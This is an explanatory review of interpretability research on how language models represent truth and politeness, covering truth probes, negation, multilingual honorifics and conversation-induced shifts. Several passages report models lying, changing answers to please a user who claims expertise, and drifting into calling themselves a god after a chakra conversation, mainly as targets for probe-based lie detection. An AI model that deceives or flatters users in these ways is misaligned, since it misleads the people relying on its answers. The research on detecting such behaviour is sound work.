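The failing probes may have detected how closely two words are associated. "The city of Paris is in France" is true, and it also contains two closely associated names. Adding "not" makes the statement false but doesn't change the association. Marks and Tegmark found a similar problem with the probability that LLaMA-2 70B assigns to a statement. This probability had a correlation of 0.85 with truth for their statements about cities, but −0.63 for the negated versions. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model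 still assigns France a higher probability than any other country.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. One is a general truth direction. The other is a polarity direction, which separates true from false statements in one sense if they are affirmative and in the opposite sense if they contain a negation. Suppose a statement's truth moves the activation by an amount *g* along the general direction and by an amount *p* along the polarity direction:

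| Statement | | General | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany | true | +g | +p |
| Berlin is the capital of France | false | −g | −p |
| Berlin is not the capital of France | true | +g | −p |
| Berlin is not the capital of Germany | false | −g | +p |

The difference of means for the two affirmative statements is (2g, 2p). Along this direction, the true negated statement scores 2(g² − p²) and the false one scores −2(g² − p²). If *g* is larger than *p*, the probe also works on negated statements. If they are equal, both statements score zero and the probe cannot distinguish them. If *p* is larger, the probe gets every negated statement wrong. Training on all four statements solves the problem, because the polarity parts cancel and leave (2g, 0).

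The same two directions appear in several models from the Llama and Gemma families. *Truth is Universal* reports that a detector that estimates them separately classified 94% of simple statements correctly. The detector also recognised 95% of lies that models told in more realistic scenarios, while an ordinary linear probe recognised 79%.

### From early layers to late ones

Bürger and colleagues looked at a single layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the relative strength of the general truth direction and the polarity direction changes across layers. From layer 4, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was nearly perfect on other statements of the same kind. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that it systematically scored true statements lower than false ones. At layer 7, the polarity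 direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had used, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the polarity direction, and the probe also worked on negated statements.

Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in LLaMA-2 13B. The truth directions for cities and for negated cities were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned. The toy example predicts exactly this. The affirmative direction is (g, p) and the negated one is (g, −p), so their cosine similarity is

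(g² − p²) / (g² + p²)

This rises from −1 towards 1 as *g* overtakes *p*. The early layers apparently represent whether the city and the country match, and later layers combine this with the "not".

The layer also matters for comparisons between models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, worked on four in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, and worked on all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models have more consistent truth directions, and that Levinstein and Herrmann's result was due to the model rather than the probe.

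The trend is plausible, but the evidence is fairly weak. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success. They also probed Llama 3.1 8B around layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong. The same model might have succeeded on more topics if they had probed it a few layers later.

### Retrieving, counting and calculating

Poulis and colleagues also varied how much work it takes to decide whether a statement is true. The table's last column shows how well true and false statements separate at layer 25.

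| Task | Example | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France | Clear |
| Negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia | Clear |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Clear |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | Some overlap |
| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund | Hardly any |
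| Counting, two countries | Exactly 2 of these six are in Germany and 1 in Greece | Hardly any |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Clear |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Poor |
| Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | Poor |

Probes trained on facts reached almost perfect scores in early to middle layers. Probes for arithmetic and for longer counts improved only in later layers, presumably because the model has to compute the answer before it can represent the statement as right or wrong. Scores dropped when the list grew from two cities to three. A model can check two cities separately, so the drop suggests that counting itself is the difficulty.

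Some probes transferred surprisingly well between tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained only on sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three kinds of factual statement. Arithmetic and geography share little vocabulary, so this is good evidence for a truth direction that isn't tied to a topic.

The poor results are harder to interpret because Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could solve the tasks. A model that hasn't finished a calculation by the full stop can't yet represent whether the answer is correct, but it may still have the concept of a correct answer.

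This explanation doesn't cover every failure. A probe trained on lists of five cities scored 0.82 on such lists, so the model did partly represent whether those statements were true. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on the five-city lists, so the model represented their truth mostly along a different direction from the one it used for the easier two-city task. The five-city statements are also longer, and all four models in the study were small, with 2 to 9 billion weights.

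### Asking for a judgement

The truth direction also changes when the prompt asks for a judgement. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, this gave a direction almost at right angles to the one they found with the bare statement. Different wordings of the instruction, such as asking for "TRUE or FALSE", gave very similar directions.

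Their control experiments suggest a reason. When they kept the question but dropped "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the one for the bare statement. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with the nonsense sentence "Green table running bright", the direction moved, though less than with a real question. The full shift therefore seems to require both the question and the cue to answer. After "Answer:", the model is about to give its verdict, whereas after a bare statement it is about to continue the text. The probe may be detecting the verdict as an upcoming answer in the first case and as a property of the statement in the second.

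Instructions improved transfer in some cases. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to factual statements presented alone, but averaged 0.96 when instructions were included.

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth directions carried over well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to other conversation formats.

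### Typos, odd word order and translation

In all these tests, the statements were in ordinary, correct English. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, asked what happens when the wording becomes less like the training text. They measured this with perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text surprising. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)]

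If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Haller and colleagues confirmed that, for one OLMo model, texts with higher perplexity tend to consist of sequences rarer in its training data.

They altered statements and questions from four datasets by adding one to five typos, inserting stray punctuation, changing the word order to that of the *Star Wars* character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"), negating the statements, or machine-translating them into French and Spanish. For each version, they trained new probes on the altered text and tested them on more text altered in the same way. This is a more lenient test than trying an old probe on new text. A probe that fails on unfamiliar text may just have learned the wrong direction, but if a newly trained probe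 also fails, the activations may no longer separate true from false at all.

With the original wording, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.98, depending on the dataset, and these scores fell as perplexity rose. The table shows the slope of this decline for probes that were small neural networks. A slope of 0 would mean that unusual wording does not lower the AUROC.

| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
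|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |

True-False contains simple statements, and the other three datasets pair questions with right or wrong answers. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor can't go below −1, so the figures are useful only for rough comparison. Larger models also tend to have lower perplexity on the same text, and a similar drop over a narrower range of perplexity gives a steeper slope, so the slopes don't establish that the largest model has the most fragile concept.

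Haller and colleagues conclude that models learn shallow representations of knowledge, tied to the phrasing they saw in training. Another explanation, at least for typos, is that the model can't retrieve the fact. A typo in "Paris", for example, can hide which city the statement is about. The truth direction then can't separate true statements from false ones, even if the model's concept of truth is intact. Training a new probe doesn't rule out this explanation.

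Two further results fit this explanation as well as the paper's own. AUROC fell about as steeply on MMLU questions that the model answers correctly, but the model had answered the original questions, not the altered ones. Llama 3.1 8B's direct judgements of whether the altered True-False statements were correct also got worse, even faster than the probes did. Misreading the altered statements would make both the model's judgements and the probes less accurate.

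The Yoda sentences are better evidence for brittleness because they keep every word intact. AUROC fell for these too, in line with the rise in perplexity. An experiment that put typos only in words that don't matter to the fact, such as "the city of", would better distinguish the two explanations.

Negation and translation departed from the link between perplexity and AUROC in different ways. Negation left both unchanged. True and false negated statements are therefore just as separable as affirmative ones, and Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed because they learned a direction that doesn't fit negated statements. Translation left perplexity about the same but lowered AUROC more than the other changes would predict, so unfamiliar wording can't be the whole explanation. The model may know fewer facts in French and Spanish, and translation errors may have changed whether some statements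 were true.

More training text on a subject doesn't obviously help either. Questions on US history had low perplexity (6.3) but a steep slope (−1.80), while those on electrical engineering had high perplexity (19.3) and a shallow slope (−0.20). However, the history questions are more than ten times as long as the engineering ones, and the probe for electrical engineering had little room to fall because it started at only 0.64.

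### One direction or many

Azizian and colleagues make the strongest case against a general truth direction. They had models answer questions from seven datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and maths, and trained a probe on each to predict whether the model's answer was correct. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and most probes did badly on other datasets. The probes for two general-knowledge datasets were an exception, with a similarity above 0.7 and good transfer between them. Training a probe on six datasets didn't fix the poor transfer to the seventh.

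These probes predicted a model's errors, whereas Marks and Tegmark used statements whose truth or falsity the model had almost certainly learned. When a model gives a wrong answer, it often has not learned the right one. A probe that predicts such errors probably detects signs of uncertainty, which may well differ between biology and arithmetic. So the result shows more about how models represent their own reliability than about how they represent truth.

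The cosine similarities are also less informative than they seem. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, point out that activations vary along relatively few directions, fewer than 100 out of 8,192 in their data. Two probes can differ greatly in the remaining directions without this affecting how they classify anything. Ying and colleagues therefore weight each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

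similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here *a* and *b* are the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. For example, the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8, so they seem nearly opposite. But if the data have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the weighted similarity is (100 − 9) / (100 + 9) = 0.83, and the probes mostly agree. In Llama 3.3 70B, the weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. A right angle between two probes therefore does not show that they transfer poorly, but Azizian and colleagues also measured poor transfer directly, and that result still stands.

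Ying and colleagues tested five kinds of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical ("I told the jury the correct information")

A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the other four. One of the five covers fictional events, which never happened, so the shared direction can't represent whether a statement matches the world. Agreement with what texts say about a subject, real or invented, would fit these results better.

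The same probes failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the model was prompted to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, including these two. Ying and colleagues infer that the model has both general and specialised truth directions, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement picks up a mixture of the two.

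But a single direction that works everywhere need not represent a single concept. If a model represented truth in geography along one axis and truth in arithmetic along an unrelated one, the direction (1, 1) would still classify both correctly. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and Bürger accepts in an online discussion of *Truth is Universal* that the paper's general direction may also be a combination of other features. The direction trained on all the datasets also can't represent factual truth alone, because it has to classify true statements as honest in most datasets and as lies in one.

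A steering experiment on Llama 3.1 8B also gave no sign that the model uses the general direction when it answers factual questions. The effects were small. Adding specialised directions raised the odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while adding the general direction lowered them by about 7%.

Success on tasks absent from a probe's training would be better evidence for a shared concept. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained probes on more than 40 datasets. According to Ying and colleagues' summary, probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on unfamiliar data, while those trained on the large collection generalised well to other tasks. Azizian and colleagues used only six training datasets, which may have been too few for the quirks specific to each dataset to cancel out.

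Probes trained on simple statements can also work on other tasks. Bao and colleagues trained a probe on short factual statements and used it to filter Llama 3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions. The model's accuracy was 55% over all its answers and 64% over the four fifths that the probe accepted. On a set of exam questions, probes trained on short statements did better than probes trained on the exam questions themselves.

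Training a model to be an assistant also changes these directions. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth detected answers given to please the user with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama's 70B model, but only 0.62 in the chat version. Ravfogel and colleagues propose that truth directions arise because true statements appear near each other. Their explanation concerns only the original training text and wouldn't predict this shift.

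### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with one direction and one cut-off classifies every statement as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested statements that a model can't classify as either, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They invented both names, so no training text could have shown whether the statement was true. Across 16 models, ordinary probes often classified such statements as true or false with high confidence, even when a added procedure allowed them to abstain. A probe with three categories, which used every token instead of only the last, did much better and also transferred better between statements about cities, medicines and word meanings.

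They conclude that models have a separate signal for "neither", and that truth and falsehood are not opposite directions. The second conclusion doesn't clearly follow, because part of the asymmetry may come from adding a third group. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, −2). The direction from the average of the other two groups is (1.5, 1) for true statements and (−1.5, 1) for false ones. The cosine similarity of these directions is −0.38, far from the −1 of exact opposites, even though true and false statements differ along only one axis.

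The signal for "neither" could also reflect unfamiliar names. "Staakess" probably reaches the model as an odd sequence of word pieces, and a probe could detect that even if the model has no concept of an undecided statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented names are only stand-ins and suggest testing with real facts that emerged after a model's training.

Paradoxes avoid this problem because they use ordinary words. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026), a small exploratory study, tested Gemma 3 4B on 85 prompts based on 17 philosophical cases, such as "This sentence is false" and a ship whose planks have all been replaced. The model had to classify each one as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. It was right 55% of the time and called 58 of the 85 statements paradoxical. A linear probe could tell coherent statements from the rest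 with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each group) of 0.79. Guessing gives 0.5, and word counts did no better. The model seems to detect that something is wrong more reliably than it identifies what is wrong. However, every coherent statement was a control written to match a puzzle, so the probe may have learned some other difference between puzzles and controls.

### What a truth probe can and can't identify

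Many of these disputes arise because training examples can't distinguish between two properties that have the same label on every example. A probe trained to detect one is identical to a probe trained to detect the other. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing. Even perfect accuracy on similar examples can't show which property the probe detects. In a new setting where the two labels are always opposite, the probe's AUROCs for the two properties must add up to 1, so a probe that scores 0.1 for one property scores 0.9 for the other.

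The negation problem is an example of this. An affirmative statement that a city is in a country is true when the two match, and negating the statement reverses this. Poulis and colleagues' probe scored close to 0 for truth on negated statements in the early layers, so it was detecting matching pairs almost perfectly.

A probe can also score low when the model's activations still encode truth. In several of Jayabahu's experiments, probes trained only on examples where truth coincided with another property scored near 0 on examples where the two differed. Probes trained on both kinds of example scored 1 on the same activations. In other models, the narrowly trained probes did follow the truth, but their training data gave no way to predict this.

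To separate truth from a property that correlates with it, researchers can include examples in which the two differ. Negated statements separate truth from association, and common misconceptions separate it from popularity. Separating truth from what well-informed people believe is much harder, because people can only label statements whose truth they know or think they know. A statement that all the experts get wrong would enter the training data with the wrong label. Bao and colleagues suspect that truth probes detect the overlap between truth and informed belief, since models learn by imitating human text.

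## Politeness as a concept learned from the conventions of each language

A phrase is polite if speakers of the language generally consider it polite, whereas a statement can be false even if most people believe it. A language model could therefore, in principle, learn the whole concept of politeness from text. But each language has its own conventions. A model trained on many languages might learn one shared concept of politeness, a separate concept for each language, or an English concept that it applies to every language.

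### What linguists mean by politeness

Most research on politeness builds on Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's 1987 theory, which assumes that people want others to respect their "face", or social self-image. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) uses the theory's two main kinds of strategy to compare people with models. Positive politeness affirms the listener, as in "What a beautiful cake!" Negative politeness reduces the imposition, as in "Sorry to bother you, but could I have a slice?" Speakers can also hint at what they want ("That cake smells good") or demand it bluntly ("Give me a slice").

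English speakers mostly show politeness by choosing and adding words, while other languages build respect into the grammar. To say "She is a doctor" in Hindi, a speaker must choose between *ve chikitsak hain*, which shows respect, and *vaha chikitsak hai*, which doesn't, as Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*. Bengali has a similar choice between the pronouns *tini* and *shey*. Japanese has respectful, humble and polite forms. The right form depends on both the listener and the person the verb refers to, according to Braun (2026) in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*. *Politeness Stereotypes and Attack Vectors* (2023) distinguishes rude, polite, formal and honorific levels in Japanese and Korean, where the levels may differ only in a verb ending.

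### Why "please" is imperfect evidence

Token counts from real requests show the difference between a softening "please" in mid-sentence and a commanding one at the start. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* measured how typical each token is of polite requests, using messages between Wikipedia editors that people had rated for politeness. Leaving out a small correction for rare tokens, the score is

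z = [log odds(token, polite) − log odds(token, other)] / √(1/a + 1/b)

where a and b are the token's counts in the polite requests and in the others. Suppose "thanks" makes up 30 of 1,000 tokens in polite requests and 10 of 1,000 in the rest. The difference in log odds is log(30/970) − log(10/990) = 1.12, and dividing by √(1/30 + 1/10) = 0.37 gives a score of about 3.1. With the same proportions but a tenth of the text, the score would be only 1.0, so a few chance occurrences can't make a token look important.

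"Thanks" had the highest score for politeness, and lower-case "please" came fourth. Capitalised "Please", which usually opens a sentence, wasn't among the top 50 tokens for polite, neutral or impolite requests. Lower-case "you" was fifth for politeness, while "You" was ninth for impoliteness. The tokenizer gives capitalised words separate tokens, so even simple counts partly reflect a word's position in the sentence. They also reflect the subject matter. The impolite list includes "revert" and "edit", which aren't rude in themselves but are things Wikipedia editors argue about.

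These scores can steer a model without changing its activations. At each step, the method takes the 100 most likely next tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 most typical of the desired tone. This multiplies their odds against the other 50 by about 4.5. When Llama 3.1 8B used this method to rewrite requests to be polite, neutral or impolite, another model recognised the intended tone 77% of the time, compared with 57% when the prompt alone asked for that tone. Shuffling the tone scores among the tokens lowered accuracy by 25 to 36 percentage points.

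Token counts therefore contain a lot of information about politeness, but the test is biased in their favour. The judging model's instructions listed thanks, apologies and "please" as signs of politeness, and the method promotes these same tokens. People checked the results of a separate experiment on reading level, but not the politeness results. Prompting was also a weak baseline, because this version of Llama was not trained to follow instructions.

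A model that relies on politeness markers will misjudge subtler cases. In *T-FIX* (2025), experts agreed with a model about "please" and "thank you", but found that it often overrated the politeness of hedges such as "I think", "maybe" and "could you". The model also took "we" as a sign of solidarity when the word referred to an institution.

### What a politeness direction captures

A politeness direction found by difference of means also includes everything else that differs between the polite and the impolite examples. Suppose a model has one axis for politeness and another for formality, and we compare the following sentences:

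| Polite sentence | Less polite sentence | Difference (politeness, formality) |
|---|---|---|
| Would you kindly reply at your convenience? | Reply now. | (2, 2) |
| Thanks a million, you're a star! | Your application is hereby refused. | (2, −2) |

Both differences have the same politeness component but are at right angles to each other. Adding the vector from the formal examples would make a text stiffer, and adding the one from the casual examples would make it chattier. Averaging the two gives (2, 0), which changes only politeness. Friendliness causes the same problem, since warm sentences tend to be both polite and informal. If politeness always goes with formality in the examples, we can't tell which of the two a direction represents, just as we can't separate truth from association using only affirmative statements.

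Braun's study of Japanese shows how much the results depend on the examples. It used TinySwallow-1.5B, a small Japanese–English model, and 56 pairs of scenarios that call for different levels of respect, such as a junior employee speaking to a client's senior manager. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt distinguished the two kinds of scenario with a balanced accuracy of 0.96 at layer 15 of 28. The difference of means scored 0.95, and a random direction scored 0.64. The model hadn't written anything yet, so the probe detected the social situation, or perhaps just words such as "client", rather than polite wording.

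A probe for situations that call for an indirect refusal scored 0.95, but Braun traces this to examples whose prompts also differed in other ways. For the honorifics, Braun reports that the model's preferred wording changed with the scenario in 93% of pairs, which would show that the model uses the information. That figure can't be right as described, because the model preferred the correct wording in 55% of scenarios of one kind and 34% of the other, and at those rates its preference could have changed in at most 89% of pairs. Braun describes how to steer with the honorific direction but hasn't yet tried it.

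### Shared and separate concepts across languages

Some of what models learn about politeness is specific to one language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found dictionary items specific to Korean. Items in the earliest layers concern basic particles and word parts, while items for polite verb endings appear around layer 9 and items for honorifics at layer 10.

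The closest test of a concept shared between languages concerns slang. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) avoided telltale words by using the same word in both slang and literal examples. "Fire", for instance, appears in "a big fire in London" and in "That movie was straight fire". They collected about 8,600 such sentences in English, Hebrew and Russian. For each language, they listed the 100 sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 9B that were active more often on slang than on literal uses.

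At layer 20, ten items were on all three lists, 30 were on two and 210 were on only one. With shuffled labels, an average of 0.7 items were on all three lists, and never more than seven. Most of what the model represents about slang is therefore tied to particular languages, but a small part is shared by all three.

To test whether this core affects what the model writes, Kialy and colleagues averaged the vectors of the ten shared items and added the result to the model's activations at different strengths. The model then completed sentences such as "In my opinion, the movie was…" in nine languages, six of which had not been used to find the items. Another model rated the formality of each text from 0 to 1. In the six new languages, which included Japanese, Hindi and Amharic, average formality fell from 0.55 under the strongest formal steering to 0.25 under the strongest informal steering.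 The correlation between steering strength and formality ranged from −0.33 in Georgian to −0.51 in Japanese. The model also used local slang rather than translating English expressions. In Russian, for example, it praised a film with the word for "bomb".

This is good evidence that a concept learned from social conventions can carry over between languages. But the concept is informality rather than politeness, since "That movie was straight fire" is informal without being impolite. The vector also changed formality mostly in the informal direction, so it is better at adding slang than at producing formal speech.

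There seems to be no published test of whether a politeness direction from one language can steer a model in another. Studies of related concepts have had mixed results. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) found that directions for figurative language, such as metaphor and sarcasm, share components across six languages. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tested 11 languages and found that directions built from word lists in several languages worked better than English ones for languages with less training text. For a model that specialises in one language, a word list in that language worked better still. Politeness may well follow a similar pattern, but honorifics make it a harder case because English has no corresponding verb forms.

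### Whether models inherit honorifics from Wikipedia

Honorifics allow an unusually direct comparison between a model's politeness and its training text, because every Hindi or Bengali sentence about a person must either use them or leave them out. Mukherjee and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each language, covering people, gods, animals and fictional characters. Wikipedia's editing rules don't specify when to use honorifics, so any pattern must come from the editors' habits. The table shows the share of articles with honorifics. The percentages in its last three rows were converted from the reported ratios.

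| Subject of the article | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78% | 87% |
| Male | 82% | 88% |
| Female | 68% | 85% |
| Over 60 years old | 87% | 94% |

Hindi editors omit honorifics for women much more often than for men. The Hindi article on Malala Yousafzai omits them, while the Bengali one includes them. In both languages, honorifics are more common for famous figures and less common for infamous figures, children and people from foreign cultures. GPT-4o's labels are less reliable for Bengali, where they agreed with native speakers on 85% of articles, compared with 93% for Hindi.

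Mukherjee and colleagues expected models to reproduce these patterns. They gave six models a description of a figure's age, gender, fame and other characteristics, and asked for a short paragraph. The models wrote it either directly in Hindi or Bengali, or in English followed by a translation. GPT-4o matched Wikipedia in some respects, such as using more honorifics for gods and famous people. When the prompt didn't name the figure, honorific use varied less with fame, age and gender than in Wikipedia. When GPT-4o translated its own English paragraphs about named figures into Hindi, it used honorifics only 56% of the time.

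That figure is well below Wikipedia's, but other comparisons are uncertain because the paper swaps Wikipedia's Hindi and Bengali percentages when it discusses the models. Its claim that most models use more honorifics than Wikipedia in Bengali may depend on this error.

The mismatch doesn't show that a model's use of honorifics is independent of its training data, because Wikipedia is only part of that data, and news, fiction and social media have their own conventions. The English paragraph contains no honorifics for the model to carry over, which explains the low figure for translations. A stronger test would be to train a model on text with altered honorifics, similar to how Nadkarni and colleagues swapped "he" and "she".

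### How people and models choose their words

Models may also differ from people in which kind of politeness they choose. Zhao and Hawkins presented scenarios in which someone asks a speaker for feedback on a performance, such as a presentation. They varied the speaker's true opinion, from zero to three hearts, and whether the speaker wanted to be informative, kind or both, or had no stated goal.

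In one experiment, models chose among eight answers, such as "It was bad" and "It wasn't terrible". GPT-4o's choices had a rank correlation of 0.75 with people's choices in an earlier study, while Llama 3.1 8B's correlation was below 0.2. Like people, the larger models often preferred "It wasn't terrible" when they had to be both honest and kind about a poor performance. But a model usually gave the same answer each time, while people's answers were spread over several options.

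In a second experiment, 156 people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) wrote their own answers. Other participants preferred the models' answers in 66% of comparisons. Zhao and Hawkins had two language models label the strategies in each answer and corrected the labels by hand. People and models gave more compliments as the rating rose. People also hedged less, but the models kept using negative politeness even when the speaker loved the performance. A listener could mistake such hedged praise for criticism.

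Zhao and Hawkins suspect that the models hedge because of training that rewards harmless answers. That is plausible, but every model in the free-writing experiment had this training, so the hedging could also come from the original training text. The study covers only English, and all three models date from 2024.

### How models respond to polite and rude prompts

A model's answers may also depend on how politely people address it. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, wrote 100 prompts in each of five tones in English, Hindi and Spanish. They sent them to five models, after a polite conversation, a rude one or none, and collected 22,500 answers. An automatic score from 0 to 1 combined eight qualities, including coherence, grammar and readability. Averaged over the five models, the results were:

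| Tone | Example | English | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive politeness | Could you please help me understand… | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Negative politeness | I am sorry to bother you, but… | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Positive impoliteness | Seriously? You don't already know…? | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Negative impoliteness | You probably do not even understand… | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
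| Plain command | Explain… | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Answers scored highest when the prompt was a plain command in English, an apologetic request in Hindi and a challenge in Spanish. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the models have learned each culture's norms, such as a preference for indirectness in Hindi. However, the differences are small and vary between models. In English, for example, Claude's answers scored highest after positive politeness and Llama's after positive impoliteness.

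The scores are also hard to compare across languages because some of the tools, such as the Flesch readability formula, were designed for English. The categories are blurred too, since "Could you please" is an indirect request, which Brown and Levinson's theory would normally count as negative politeness. Above all, the experiment measures how a model responds to politeness, not how it represents the concept. A model could represent rudeness accurately and still answer rude prompts as well as polite ones, or it could answer them worse only because they are less clear.

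### The pull of English

English made up 89.7% of Llama 2's training text and Chinese only 0.13%. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this imbalance affects the model's internal concepts. The researchers gave the model four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by the French word "fleur", and used the logit lens to see which token each layer favoured. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word for "flower" nor the English one had a noticeable probability. In the middle layers, the English word's probability rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only towards the end. The same happened when the model filled a gap in a Chinese sentence, which involves no translation.

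Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers of Llama 2 represent concepts in a space of their own, which lies closer to English words than to those of other languages. They don't conclude that the model translates everything into English, but they worry that this closeness could bias it towards English ways of expressing things. However, their experiment used simple words, mostly nouns, and didn't test social concepts.

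Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied eight European languages in three newer models, Qwen3 4B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, in *When Language Representations Interact*. For each of the 28 pairs of languages, they averaged the differences between the output vectors of translated words, then compared the resulting directions using Park and colleagues' causal inner product. Directions for pairs with no language in common were mostly close to perpendicular, and the remaining overlap was larger for related languages. Adding a direction shifted the odds of individual words but gave only limited control over the language of the generated text. The study doesn't show whether these models still have an English bias, because it examined output vectors rather than the middle layers, where Wendler and colleagues found that bias.

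Gemma 2 showed signs of a bias towards English when Kialy and colleagues steered it towards slang. About 10% of the texts switched language, mostly to English. Even some dictionary items that responded to slang only in Hebrew or Russian favoured English tokens when projected onto the vocabulary. The measurement may have a similar bias, since GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of texts in all nine languages, and people checked its ratings only in English, Hebrew, Russian and German, where its scores correlated with theirs at 0.62. A Thai or Amharic text that it rated as formal may simply have met an English speaker's idea of formality.

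## How stable concepts are in models and in people

A probe for truth can fail when the wording of a statement changes, or when only the conversation before it changes. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of the conversation on Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, using yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They had the model read each question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activations at the answer. This shows how the model represents both answers, including the one it wouldn't have given.

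They trained a linear probe on 90% of the questions to separate correct answers from wrong ones, and tested it on the rest. "Yes" was correct about as often as "No", so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting the word "yes". They summarised the results as a margin, added up over all questions:

margin = Σ [score of correct answer − score of wrong answer]

Suppose a probe scores the correct answer to one question 3 and the wrong answer −2, and scores the correct answer to a second question 2 and the wrong answer −1. The differences are 5 and 3, so the margin, which is their sum, is 8. If the correct and wrong answers swapped scores, the margin would be −8, and the probe would classify the wrong answers as true.

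### Opposite day

After a very short conversation, the margin reversed, and wrong answers to unrelated science questions scored higher than correct ones. The user said it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two example exchanges followed, and in one the model's answer was that all the Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction for ethics in the same way, and it also reversed. Both results held in Qwen3 14B.

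This doesn't mean the model now represented sound as travelling through a vacuum. In an ordinary conversation, the true answer is also the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe trained only on such conversations may detect either property. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day prompts, and labelled the answers by their truth in both. The new probe has to distinguish true answers from false ones even when the user has asked for falsehoods. They used it in all the later probing experiments.

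### When the conversation changes what counts as true

Lampinen and colleagues then gave Gemma two conversations that it had not taken part in, formatted as if it had written the model's side. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras, supposed energy centres in the body, and eventually describes itself as a god. The table shows how often Gemma answered questions correctly after each conversation.

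| Questions about | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

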